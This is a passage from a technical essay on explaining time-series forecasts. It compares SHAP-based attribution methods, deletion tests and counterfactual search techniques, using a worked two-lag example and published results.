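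Pizarroso Gonzalo then tested the models with inputs removed. Removing a handful of top-ranked lags barely changed AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, but removing all the lags of a true driver lowered it substantially. A high SHAP rank for a single lag is therefore poor evidence that the model depends on that lag, because neighbouring lags can replace it.

The study also compared ways of shuffling an input to test how much a model relies on it. Shuffling blocks of consecutive values, which keeps their local order, gave more conservative and more reliable estimates than shuffling single values. With seasonal series, it could also change the ranking of the drivers. These results come from a draft working paper on artificial data, so the size of the effect on real sales or power series is unknown, but its direction is what we would expect from the arithmetic of A and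 B.

### Larger players

One remedy is to treat a block of neighbouring lags as a single player that is either present or missing, so that the block receives credit as a whole. Shapley's formula allows this because it works for any set of players.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), an early adaptation of SHAP to sequences, computes Shapley values for whole variables, whole time steps, or single cells (one variable at one time step). The paper applies the method to a recurrent network that detects bank-account takeovers. In the sequences that the network flagged, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, and older events contributed so little that the researchers could cut those sequences to 10% of their length. Treating a time step as one player groups the variables observed at that moment, which helps if they duplicate each other but does not address the correlation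 between one step and the next.

WindowSHAP treats each stretch of time as one player. Hertel and colleagues built a variant for their load data with one player for each of the seven past days and one for each of the six covariates. With 13 players, it needs 26,000 model runs instead of 4.4 million. When SHAP leaves out a past day, their software replaces it with 24 consecutive hours from the training data. The curve within that day is therefore realistic, but it may jump at midnight, where the replacement meets a real day.

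That boundary is the weak point of every window method. If each hour is 0.9 times the previous hour plus noise, lengthening the windows from 5 to 24 hours reduces the correlation between the averages of adjacent windows from 0.71 to 0.26. But the last hour of one window and the first hour of the next still have a correlation of 0.9, and if the boundary falls between lag 1 and lag 2, forecasters A and B get exactly the same conflicting marginal values as before.

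An analyst can avoid boundaries in time by treating all lags of a variable as one player. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes one such method, Vector SHAP, and argues that economists often care more about the total contribution of interest rates than about that of the rate five months ago. The forecasting function in *shapr* offers the same grouping with conditional Shapley values. Grouping removes the ambiguity among the lags of one series because they no longer receive separate credit. The division of credit between two correlated series, such as temperature and hours of daylight, remains ambiguous.

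Other methods combine both kinds of grouping. ShaTS uses groups that the analyst defines in advance. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, derive them from the data in two steps:

1. They measure the statistical dependence between each pair of variables, including non-linear dependence, and cluster the variables accordingly.
2. Within each cluster, they look for moments when the distribution of the values shifts, and cut the time axis there.

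The method treats each cluster of variables over one segment of time as one player. On four real datasets, including one on power systems, it scored highest in a deletion test, which removes inputs in order of importance and records how the output changes. On artificial data, its overlap with the known patterns was 24.4% higher than the next-best method's.

Cutting the input window where the distribution shifts makes more sense than cutting it every midnight, because it keeps steady stretches together. But GroupSegment-SHAP recalculates the cuts for each window, so Monday's and Tuesday's explanations may be based on different segments. It also can't identify which lag within a segment mattered. In a comparison in *TempShap*, the signal was centred on lag positions 9 and 17 of a 24-step window, but GroupSegment-SHAP placed the centres at 13.0 and 11.5.

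*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests whether sequence methods can handle redundancy. In one test, one input is always a fixed multiple of another, so two models with different formulas make the same predictions on any data that can occur but differ elsewhere. This is the case of A and B with a correlation of 1. Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP handled spurious links caused by autocorrelation, but failed when their baseline values pushed inputs off the data manifold. ShapTime, which also assigns credit to stretches of time, failed whenever autocorrelation was present. Counting these results as failures assumes that models with the same predictions on real data should get the same explanations, which is the conditional position in the dispute over value functions.

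### A surrogate with readable features

*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) explains a surrogate model trained to imitate the forecaster, and leaves the forecaster itself unchanged. It runs the forecaster at many points in the history, then trains an XGBoost tree model to reproduce the resulting forecasts from features that people can read, such as last week's sales, a six-week average, the month or a holiday. TreeSHAP can then compute SHAP values for the surrogate quickly.

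The explanation is only as accurate as the surrogate's copy of the forecaster. Raykar and colleagues measured how closely surrogates matched six forecasters on five datasets, using a scaled error where 1 is roughly the error of a naive forecast. For US unemployment, the surrogate's error was 0.02 when it copied a forecaster that repeats the last value, 0.66 for a six-month moving average, and about 6 for Prophet and XGBoost, the two most complex forecasters. Even an XGBoost surrogate could not closely copy an XGBoost forecaster. The method therefore works best on simple models, which need little explanation, and SHAP values for the complex ones may describe a noticeably different model.

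Multi-step forecasts add a further complication because the surrogate predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in as input. At the tenth step, "lag 1" is therefore the surrogate's prediction for the ninth.

Readable features can also increase the redundancy. Suppose the surrogate for forecaster B may use lag 1, lag 2 and their average. It can copy B exactly by putting a weight of 1 on the average, or 0.5 on each lag. For the same forecast, the marginal Shapley values are 1.75 for the average in the first case, and 1 and 0.75 for the two lags in the second. TsSHAP did identify the six-week mean when it explained a six-week moving average, which is helpful, but the Shapley formula doesn't require that result.

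### Exact formulas for linear models

Shapley values for some classical forecasters can be computed without sampling. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) derives formulas for autoregressive models, which predict from a weighted sum of lags. As in any linear model, the Shapley value of a lag is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the value that replaces it when it is missing. The formula removes the sampling error but not the ambiguity. With the mean as the replacement, A still gets (2, 0) and B still gets (1, 0.75).

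Villani and colleagues extend the formula to moving-average models and to VARMAX, a family of linear models for several series with outside variables. Moving-average models here predict from past shocks, the differences between past values and their forecasts. The derivation replaces each shock with the change from one value to the next, but the two are equal only if each forecast was the previous value. In the running example, the natural forecast of x1 from x2 was 0.9 · 1.5 = 1.35, so the shock was 0.65, while the change was 0.5. The autoregressive formula is sound, but the formulas for models with a moving-average part hold only under this substitution.

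Villani and colleagues also propose Time Consistent SHAP, which lets only variables form coalitions and fixes the history from the oldest step forward. For ten steps and seven variables, this reduces the number of coalitions from about 10²¹ to 1,280. They suggest that the method might avoid the problem of autocorrelation because it doesn't compare time steps with each other, but say this needs more theory. The two-lag example is a partial test. With a single series and missing values set to zero, as in their experiments, the method reveals lag 2 and then lag 1. This adds 0.75 and then 1 for B, and 0 and then 2 for A. These are the marginal values again, as they would be for any linear model of one series.

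### One value for each cell and forecast step

*TempShap*, by contrast, uses the smallest possible players, treating each cell (one variable at one time step) as a player. It computes a separate set of values for each step of the forecast. For weather data from Jena, with 14 variables over 24 hours, this gives 336 players and 24 sets of values.

The value function is the negative squared error of the forecast when only the cells in S are known:

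v(S) = −( y − f(x_S) )²

Here y is the value the series later took, and missing cells take their training mean. A positive Shapley value means that knowing the cell reduced the error. Suppose the next value in the running example is 1.75. Without any inputs, both models predict 0, for a squared error of 3.06. B predicts 1.75 exactly, and the reduction in error is split into 1.75 for lag 1 and 1.31 for lag 2. A predicts 2, and the split is 3.00 and 0. Lag 2's share is therefore 43% for B and 0% for A, the same as with ordinary marginal values. If the series had fallen to 0 instead, lag 1 would have received −4 from A, even with the same model and forecast.

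TempShap estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the cells and using each order together with its reverse. For a linear forecaster, one order and its reverse give the exact values, because the squared error contains only terms for single cells and pairs of cells, and each cell in a pair comes first in one of the two orders.

The method recovered signals planted at known lags to within about one lag. This is limited evidence about real series, because the values in the artificial series were independent from one time step to the next. The researchers chose independent values so that only the planted lag would carry the information, but this also removed the autocorrelation that makes real series difficult. On real data, most profiles over lags were nearly flat. In eight of nine cases, conditional filling moved the profile's centre by only about one lag, but a flat profile has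 its centre near the middle of the window however the values are filled.

A second artificial test examined redundant inputs, using two variables that were equally noisy copies of one hidden signal. When their correlation was 0.98, removing each variable separately and adding the losses accounted for only 50% of the loss from removing both. TempShap attributed 104% of that loss to the pair. At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

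The squared error helps explain the 50%. Hiding both copies moves the forecast about twice as far as hiding one, so it increases the squared error by about four times as much, which is twice the sum of the increases from hiding each copy separately. Averaging over feature orderings corrects the pair's total but does not determine how much of it to assign to each copy.

The pair's total attribution also depends on the choice of players. When the researchers treated whole variables as players instead of cells, the same pair received 347% of its joint value on average, split unevenly between the copies. Larger players can make the off-manifold problem worse, because hiding a variable's entire history while its near-copy stays in place creates an input far from any real one.

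*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) also divides forecast error among lags, but first averages it over the whole test sample. This gives one global value for each lag and avoids a separate Shapley calculation for every window. The paper also offers a measure, modelled on partial autocorrelation, that replaces one lag at a time and keeps the rest fixed. Such a measure gives low scores to lags whose neighbours carry the same information, so it shows what each lag adds to the others rather than dividing their shared contribution among them.

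### What deletion tests measure

The correct attributions for real data are unknown, so researchers often judge attributions by deletion. They rank the inputs, delete them from the top down, and prefer the ranking that makes the model's predictions worsen sooner. But a model with a fixed window can't run with a gap, so "deleting" a value means replacing it, usually with that input's mean.

In the running example the mean is 0, so deleting lag 2 turns today's input (2, 1.5) into (2, 0). When lag 1 is 2, the expected value of lag 2 is about 1.8, and 0 lies 4.1 conditional standard deviations below that. The test therefore creates the same kind of off-manifold input that marginal SHAP uses. The alternative is to replace a deleted lag with its expected value given the other lag. The next table shows the forecasts under both methods, including those of forecaster C, the copy of A that returns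 0 when its lags differ by more than 1.5.

| | Original forecast | Lag 1 deleted, mean | Lag 2 deleted, mean | Lag 1 deleted, conditional | Lag 2 deleted, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.35 | 2 |
| Forecaster B | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.425 | 1.9 |
| Forecaster C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 2 |

Replacing lag 2 with the mean sets off the fault filter, so lag 2 looks as important to C as lag 1 in the deletion test. A SHAP method that credits lag 2 for the same reason would pass the test, but this would show only that both procedures set off the filter.

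*TempShap* contains the clearest evidence that the choice of filling method matters in practice. It compared rankings on three datasets, with three kinds of model and three training runs each. The rivals included one-at-a-time deletion and PAX-TS (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025), which measures how the forecast responds to small local changes in the input. With mean filling, TempShap's rankings beat PAX-TS in 24 of the 27 runs and one-at-a-time deletion in 26. With conditional filling, the same rankings beat PAX-TS in only 3 runs and one-at-a-time deletion in 11.

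A poor conditional model doesn't seem to explain the reversal. The conditional filling worked badly on some inputs from one dataset, ETTh1, but even with that dataset excluded, TempShap beat one-at-a-time deletion in only 5 of 18 runs.

Part of TempShap's lead under mean filling came from the signs of its values. Its ranking puts the cells that reduced the error first, so they are deleted before those that increased it. Midway through the deletions, the model is left with mostly misleading cells and sometimes predicts worse than with no information, which the score counts in the ranking's favour. With cells ranked by absolute value instead, TempShap beat PAX-TS in only 14 of 27 runs.

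Conditional filling also biases deletion tests. It restores much of a deleted lag's information from its neighbours, so it penalises a ranking that leaves near-copies in place. Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) explain models that predict patients' survival from repeated visits. In *DynSHAP*, they note that deletion with background data directly favours marginal methods. Kim and Park's deletion scores for GroupSegment-SHAP also rely on masked inputs and need the same caution.

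*TempShap* lists further limits. The evidence that redundancy explains its advantage comes only from the artificial example, and the experiments tested only one model of each kind. It also leaves open why the ranking depends so heavily on the deletion method.

### Realistic filling and models trained for gaps

Conditional filling can also be used to compute Shapley values. Anokhina and colleagues divide each patient's history into time bins and use a linear model to predict the values in each bin from the previous one. On artificial data with strong dependence over time, this halved the error against the known Shapley values for one survival model, from 0.0064 to 0.0032, but roughly doubled it for another, from 0.0135 to 0.0273. They suggest that the second model may not have learned the linear dependence.

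Hertel and colleagues avoid filling gaps by training a forecaster, SHAPformer, that accepts them. It is a Transformer, a network that combines its inputs using attention weights. Setting an input's attention score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so later layers receive nothing from it. During training, each past day and each covariate is hidden with a probability of 50%, so the model learns to forecast from whatever remains. With 13 groups there are 8,192 coalitions, few enough to run them all. Explaining a load forecast exactly took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for an approximation by Permutation SHAP.

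The software uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped inputs. It first treats the past load as one player alongside the covariates, then divides that player's credit among the seven days. Splitting the past load into more days therefore doesn't change its total credit.

SHAPformer was almost as accurate as an ordinary Transformer on the load data, with a typical error of 265.9 megawatts against 263.1, and it was more accurate on electricity prices. Training on the load data took 3.5 hours instead of about 16 minutes.

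Hertel and colleagues argue that the result is true both to the model and to the data, because a model trained this way learns to use any of several correlated inputs. In the two-lag example, where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, an ideal model trained this way predicts 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 from both lags or from lag 1 alone, and 0.81 · 1.5 = 1.215 from lag 2 alone. The Shapley values are then 1.19 for lag 1 and 0.61 for lag 2.

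These are the conditional values of the forecaster 0.9·x1, and the model has now been trained on every coalition, which repairs the off-manifold problem. But lag 2 still gets a third of the credit for a forecast that doesn't change with lag 2 when lag 1 is present. The values describe how the model behaves across all possible gaps in its inputs, rather than which inputs it uses when none are missing. The method also can't explain an existing A or B without retraining it first.

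On artificial load data, SHAPformer's global importances were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for WindowSHAP and 8.0 for Permutation SHAP. Hertel and colleagues computed the reference importances by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, without resampling any input that the known inputs already determined. This reference suits a method that respects dependence between inputs. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of a model that had learned other patterns would differ from the reference.

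The real load data reproduce the puzzle of A and B on a larger scale. SHAPformer's most important input was the past load. For the ordinary Transformer, Permutation SHAP and WindowSHAP put more weight on the hour and the day of the week, and much less on the past load. The two models' errors differed by about 1%. Hertel and colleagues accept that a forecaster could reasonably rely on either kind of information. Since both the model and the explanation method changed, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in attributions comes from each.

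SHAPformer's explanations were not steadier across training runs either. Over five runs, the importance of an input group varied with an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points on the load data and 1.8 on the price data. For the three SHAP methods applied to the ordinary Transformer, the average was 0.4 to 0.75 points on the load data and 0.7 to 0.85 on the price data.

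## What a single counterfactual tells about a forecast

A forecast such as forecaster B's 1.75 has no natural opposite, so a counterfactual needs a chosen target. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* that any tiny change to a regression model's input can change its output. Lowering lag 1 by 0.001 would bring B's forecast to 1.7495, but that explains nothing. Someone has to decide how large a change in the output counts and, in forecasting, at which future steps.

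### Choosing a target

The simplest rule is a threshold, such as "at most 1.4". Spooner and colleagues call thresholds brittle because a slightly different one can produce a very different counterfactual. This can happen with forecaster C, the copy of A that returns 0 when its two lags differ by more than 1.5. C predicts 2 today. Suppose a stock manager wants the nearest history, in straight-line distance, that would have kept the forecast at or below a ceiling. For a ceiling of 1.4, the nearest history lowers lag 1 from 2 to 1.4, a change of 0.6. For a ceiling of 1.2, lowering lag 1 alone would take a change of 0.8. It is a smaller change, about 0.71, to raise lag 1 to just over 2.5 and lower lag 2 to just under 1, which triggers the fault filter so that C returns 0. The nearest counterfactual therefore raises lag 1 under the slightly stricter ceiling instead of lowering it.

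Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with a score for each possible output y:

score(y) = z² · exp(−z²), with z = (y − f(x)) / w

The score is zero at the original forecast f(x), peaks where the output has moved by w, and fades beyond that. For B with w = 0.75, the peaks are at 1.0 and 2.5, and a one-sided version keeps only one of them. The score therefore doesn't steer the search toward trivial or extreme shifts, but the analyst still has to pick w. The R package described in *counterfactuals* (2023) leaves the choice to the user, who can specify any interval. One of its methods returns the closest real records whose predictions fall inside that interval.

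A target for a whole horizon may be unreachable. Suppose B forecasts several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in. Today's forecasts begin 1.75, 1.875, 1.8125. Whatever the two starting values, each change is half the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction. No history can make B's forecast rise twice in a row, so a narrow target band that climbs steadily has no counterfactual. Spooner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

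For a probabilistic forecast, one must also choose whether the target concerns the mean, a percentile or the whole distribution. In *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues derive a formula for how salient each observed time step is to such a forecast, and link this measure to counterfactual reasoning.

### How ForecastCF searches

The target in ForecastCF is a band with a lower bound αₜ and an upper bound βₜ at each future step t. The search has four steps:

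1. Run the forecaster on the real history and mark every future step whose forecast ŷₜ lies outside the band.
2. For the marked steps only, add up (ŷₜ − αₜ)² + (ŷₜ − βₜ)².
3. Calculate how this sum responds to each past value, and shift each past value slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Forecast again from the altered history. Repeat until every step is inside the band or the search has made 100 updates.

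The sum of the two squares is smallest halfway between the bounds, so the search moves each marked forecast towards the middle of the band and stops once the forecast is inside. With B and a band from 0.9 to 1.1, both lags fall at the same rate until the forecast reaches 1.1, when the history is about (1.35, 0.85).

The updates use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each past value, and this affects the counterfactual history they produce. If a linear forecaster had weights of 0.9 on lag 1 and 0.1 on lag 2, plain gradient descent would change lag 1 nine times as much as lag 2. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so it would change both by nearly equal amounts, making the two lags appear about equally important.

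Wang and colleagues scale each series by the range of its training data and set Adam's learning rate to 0.001. One update usually moves a value by about the learning rate, so 100 updates can move it by roughly a tenth of that range. This limited movement helps explain why the altered histories stay close to the originals even though the loss doesn't penalize distance. It also means the search may stop before reaching a distant target.

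### What ForecastCF achieved

Because the search can fail, Wang and colleagues measure how far it succeeds. The validity ratio is the share of forecast steps inside the band. Stepwise validity counts only the unbroken run of valid steps from the start of the horizon. A 12-step forecast that misses the band at the first step and then stays inside it has a validity ratio of 0.92 but a stepwise validity of zero. Two other measures describe the change to the history. Proximity is the straight-line distance from the original, and compactness is the share of past values that stay nearly the same.

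ForecastCF was tested with four neural forecasters on six datasets, including cash withdrawals, tourism, share prices and the blood pressure of hospital patients. The target band for the forecast started around the median of the input window, and its width was based on the window's standard deviation. One baseline looked up the training history whose later values came closest to the band. The other multiplied the real history by the desired percentage change.

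ForecastCF had the highest validity ratio in all 24 combinations of dataset and forecaster, ranging from 0.56 for share prices with one model to 1.00 for cash withdrawals with two models. ForecastCF also left more past values unchanged than either baseline. The retrieved histories were real but much farther from the original inputs, at average distances of 1.3 to 3.4, compared with 0.01 to 0.91 for ForecastCF. In a further test on banking data, validity rose with wider bands and fell with targets farther from the original level.

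These bands were partly tailored to the input, which made them easier for forecasts to reach. For cash withdrawals with the Seq2seq model, ForecastCF left 98% of past values unchanged, yet 99.5% of forecast steps fell inside the band. Most of those forecasts must have been in the band, or very near it, before the input was changed.

Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) criticise input-dependent targets for this reason in *ConTex*. They retested ForecastCF with flat and rising target bands set independently of the individual input. On the cash-withdrawal data, its validity ratio was between 0.32 and 0.62, compared with at least 0.995 in the original experiments. The forecasters were different, so the targets may not account for the whole drop. Voets and colleagues were also testing ForecastCF against their own method, which trains one network to produce counterfactuals for any input. Still,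 adding a constant to the history gave a higher validity ratio than ForecastCF in all 16 of their comparisons. Adding the constant changed over 96% of past values, so it gives little idea of which ones matter.

Voets and colleagues also warn that small distances can be misleading. A search that barely changes the history scores well on proximity and compactness, but if the resulting forecast misses the target, the search has not produced a counterfactual.

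### Changing other inputs or projected futures

ForecastCF alters the past values of the series it forecasts, whereas a sales manager is more likely to ask about prices or advertising. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, therefore changes only the covariates. The method, CET-X, minimises

Σ wₜ · (targetₜ − forecastₜ)² + λ · d(new covariates, original covariates)

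The weights wₜ determine how much each time step counts, and a larger λ keeps the covariates closer to their real values. Users can exclude variables that nobody controls, such as the weather. The target covers recent past steps because future covariates are not yet known, so there would be no real values to measure the distance from.

Kinjo tested the method on an artificial series in which each value was 0.6 times the previous one, plus 0.2 times one covariate, 0.5 times another, and noise. For this linear case, the best counterfactual can be calculated exactly, and the numerical search came close to it. Across 196 windows, the average change to the latest value was 0.72 for the first covariate and 1.72 for the second. The ratio between them, about 2.4, is close to the 2.5 ratio of their true weights. The changes at each earlier time step were about 0.58 times as large as those at the next,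 as expected for a series that carries over 0.6 of its value.

With real data, the counterfactual depended on which covariates were allowed to change. Kinjo fitted a neural network to 61 months of Japanese web searches for sake, with searches for Japanese cuisine and for hot pot as covariates. When only cuisine searches could change, the counterfactual raised them steadily. When only hot-pot searches could change, it raised them mostly in the latest months. When both could change, cuisine searches began low and then rose, while hot-pot searches began high. All three counterfactuals show how the model's forecast could have reached the same target, but they don't show whether promoting hot pot would sell sake, which is a separate, causal question.

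CET-X has no penalty for jagged changes over time. Kinjo measures smoothness only afterwards, by adding up how abruptly each covariate changes direction or speed from one step to the next.

*Navigating Time's Possibilities* uses a genetic search that accounts for plausibility as it runs. The search keeps past values fixed and looks for future paths of the input variables that would produce the desired forecast. Quantile regressions trained for each variable predict points in the distribution of its next value, such as the value that only 10% of outcomes would fall below. The algorithm searches over quantiles instead of raw values. A candidate might put one variable at its 40% quantile for the next step and another at its 70% quantile, and the regressions convert these quantiles into values step by step.

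The search keeps a population of 200 candidates, combines and mutates the better ones over up to 100 generations, and scores each on its distance from the target, its similarity to the original data, and its likelihood. The similarity measure compares only the proportions of the values, so doubling every value does not change the similarity score. For B, multiplying both lags by 4/7 gives a forecast of 1.0, and the new history would score as identical to the old one on this measure.

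The researchers applied the method to a vacuum system at a Brazilian food company, where a rise in pressure can spoil the process that removes odours. The data had 33 variables, recorded every three seconds, and the forecast was for 30 seconds ahead. The search found an acceptable scenario in 28 of 30 runs. In the published example, the target was 5.0 pascals, the acceptable range was 4.0 to 6.0, and the projected pressure was 5.87. The researchers rated this scenario's likelihood at 42.9%, based on how far its quantiles were from the middle ones. Each regression limits how one variable may follow from recent data, so the method prevents sudden jumps better than it prevents odd combinations of variables at the same moment.

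### What "one outcome" can mean

When critics say a counterfactual explains only one outcome, they may mean that it applies to one input window, one target, or one model, or that it is one of many valid answers.

The window hardly matters for B, because lowering both lags by 0.75 lowers the forecast by 0.75 from any starting point. For a nonlinear model, the window can matter a great deal. In a second simulation, Kinjo let the covariates act mainly through their squares, so moving one away from zero in either direction tends to raise the series. Over 195 windows, the suggested change to the latest value of the stronger covariate ranged from −1.43 to 1.43 and averaged −0.04, so a change that was right for one window would often have been wrong for another.

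How the target affects a counterfactual also depends on the model. Halving the distance to B's target halves the changes to the inputs, while C's counterfactuals changed lag 1 in opposite directions for ceilings of 1.4 and 1.2. Trying several targets to check for such reversals takes fairly little compute. The search by Spooner and colleagues can handle several targets at once and learns from its earlier runs of the model.

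A refit can make a counterfactual invalid. The nearest history that brings A's forecast to 1.0 is (1, 1.5), because A reads only lag 1. For B, it is (1.25, 0.75). Each history gives a forecast of 1.25 in the other model, so each counterfactual would become invalid if a refit turned its model into the other. Counterfactuals also differed greatly between models on real cash-withdrawal data. ForecastCF changed an average of only 2% of past values for Seq2seq but 92% for N-Beats, which was more accurate on those data. Nearly every forecast step reached the band in both cases.

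Many histories can reach the same target. Kinjo notes that the best one is unique when the forecaster is linear and the distance is a sum of squares, but that machine-learning models seldom have this guarantee.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, compared how much the fitted model and the search contribute to the variety among counterfactuals. They explained random forests that predict income, using 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, a popular counterfactual generator. Changing the search seed altered the average number of changed features more than changing the model seed did, and switching between DiCE variants made a larger difference still. The test used only random forests and no time series, so refitting the model could well matter more when the inputs are strongly autocorrelated lags.

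### Which valid answer the search returns

Bringing B from 1.75 to 1.0 requires the two lags to add up to 2 instead of 3.5. Four of the possible histories are:

| Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lags changed | Total absolute change | Straight-line distance | Relative likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.00005 |
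| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1 |

The last column assumes normally distributed lags and compares each history with the most likely one that meets the target.

Lowering both lags by 0.75 gives the smallest straight-line distance. Changing a single lag gives the fewest changes, but it could be either lag. Four counterfactuals tie on total absolute change, which is the measure Wachter and colleagues recommend, apart from a rescaling that makes no difference here because both lags have the same spread. In practice, the starting point of the search or a small error in estimating the spread would determine which counterfactual the search returns.

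The histories also differ in plausibility. When lag 2 is 1.5, a lag 1 of 0.5 is about 2 standard deviations below its expected value. When lag 1 is 2, a lag 2 of 0 is about 4 standard deviations below. A limit of 3 standard deviations would therefore rule out changing only lag 2 but still allow changing only lag 1. Choosing the most likely history gives (1, 1), which happens to bring A's forecast to 1.0 as well. A and B nearly agree where data are common, so a plausible counterfactual for one is more likely to work for the other.

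A quantile limit can also make the target unreachable. If lag 2 stays at 1.5 and lag 1 must lie above its 5% quantile, lag 1 can't go below 0.63, so B's forecast can't go below 1.07.

Constraints have a similar effect outside forecasting. In a diabetes example from *CERTIFAI* (2019), the unconstrained search produced a counterfactual that required a high-risk patient to reduce their body mass index to 10.1, which is not feasible. After the researchers limited each feature's range, the explanation was that the risk would have disappeared if the patient's glucose had been lower by 34.

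A counterfactual time series can be unrealistic even when each value stays within its normal range. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) note in *What-If Explanations Over Time* that changing one time step may require matching changes at others to keep the pattern realistic. The usual preference for changing few values can therefore work against realism. Their survey covers methods for classifying time series and lists forecasting as future work. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *GenFacts* after testing a generator of realistic series on radar gestures and handwriting. The generator improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods and got the best interpretability scores in a human study.

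There is no agreed standard for weighing these trade-offs. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking that they are valid. This allows selective reporting. For example, someone who wants to avoid discussing the latest sales figure could truthfully say that B would have predicted 1.0 if the figure before it had been 0.

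Hinns and colleagues show how hard such selection can be to detect. In one demonstration, a provider claims to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoids any that alter sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who reran the procedure would find no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing and publishing the procedure in advance, because checking explanations afterwards is unreliable.

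### Offering several counterfactuals

If many counterfactuals are valid, one remedy is to show several. The review *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) argues that most methods combine several criteria into a single score, seldom with a justification, and so return one counterfactual that may not suit the user's needs. When those needs are unknown, a varied set is more likely to include something useful.

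DiCE, the best-known method of this kind, searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019, *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*). It penalises missed target predictions and distance from the original input, and rewards distance between the counterfactuals. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair. For two counterfactuals at distance D, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

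On four datasets about loans, credit, income and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even in sets of ten. Simpler methods often produced duplicates or failed when generating larger sets. For one loan dataset, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their continuous features as those from simpler methods, but its counterfactuals were generally farther from the original input.

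Diversity can conflict with plausibility when inputs are correlated. The four histories for B are equally far from the original, measured by the average change per lag, so only the diversity term distinguishes between them. The pair (1.25, 0.75) and (1, 1) scores 0.36 for diversity, while the pair (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 0) scores 0.84. DiCE would therefore prefer the second pair, which contains the two least plausible histories. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that changing features independently can produce impossible people, such as someone who gains a degree and gets younger, and suggest filtering these out afterwards.

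Building the rules into the search makes the counterfactuals less varied. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses rules that forbid certain combinations of values. On census data, its counterfactuals were 16.1 apart on average, compared with 21.7 for DiCE. When lags have a correlation of 0.9, the plausible region is narrow, so a realistic set of counterfactuals for B would contain fairly similar histories.

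*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes another approach, an ensemble that collects counterfactuals from several methods and discards any that is worse than another on at least one relevant criterion and better on none. If the criteria are number of changes, straight-line distance and likelihood, this would remove only (2, 0) from the four histories for B, because (0.5, 1.5) matches it on the first two and is far more likely. The user would still have to choose among the other three.

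Even a good set of counterfactuals mainly describes the model near one input. Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original case and a few counterfactuals, as a stand-in for what a person might learn from them. The classifier predicted the model's outputs about as well as LIME, a method designed to approximate a model locally, but they tested it only on points within a limited distance of the original.

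### When one case is enough

A single counterfactual is enough for many users, despite its narrow scope. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would get it approved. A list of important features may not help, because changing the most important one may be impossible or may not be enough to reverse the decision. Similarly, when pressure is rising in the vacuum plant, one feasible way to return it to normal within 30 seconds is more useful to the operator than a description of the model's behavior over several months.

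Engineers investigating a single error may also need only one case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) explains models that diagnose faults in supercomputers from hundreds of measurements. The method replaces a few whole series with the same measurements from a real run that the model classified differently. An explanation might be that the model would not have reported a memory leak if free memory had not been falling. The operator can then check the logs of the comparison run. Each replacement series is real, but it may never have occurred together with the series that were kept.

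This defence is strongest if the model stays the same. Mothilal and colleagues assume that it does. A loan applicant who spends two years following a counterfactual may face a refitted model, but an engineer examining yesterday's forecast can keep the exact version that produced it.

SHAP's formula gives a single set of values once someone has chosen a value function, whereas a counterfactual search can give several answers. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) rejects this as an objection to counterfactuals, arguing that a unique set of importance weights is no advantage if the weights explain the decision badly. In one of its case studies with many features, finding short, consistent explanations by counterfactual search was much faster than computing the weights.

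A single SHAP explanation is local, just as a single counterfactual is. Critics who say that counterfactuals cover only one outcome while SHAP describes the model are comparing SHAP values averaged over a dataset with a single counterfactual.

The two methods can reveal equally much about B from one window. If someone knows that B is linear and that its inputs average 0, dividing the marginal Shapley values (1 and 0.75) by the lags (2 and 1.5) gives a weight of 0.5 for each lag. The counterfactual nearest in straight-line distance gives the same weights, because it changes each lag in proportion to its weight, and the change in the forecast determines the scale. A counterfactual that changes only lag 1 gives only the weight of lag 1.

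## Building model-wide explanations from single cases

One window was enough to recover forecaster B's weights only because B is linear. Describing most other forecasters as a whole requires combining explanations from many windows, which can lose much of the information in them.

### Averaging SHAP values

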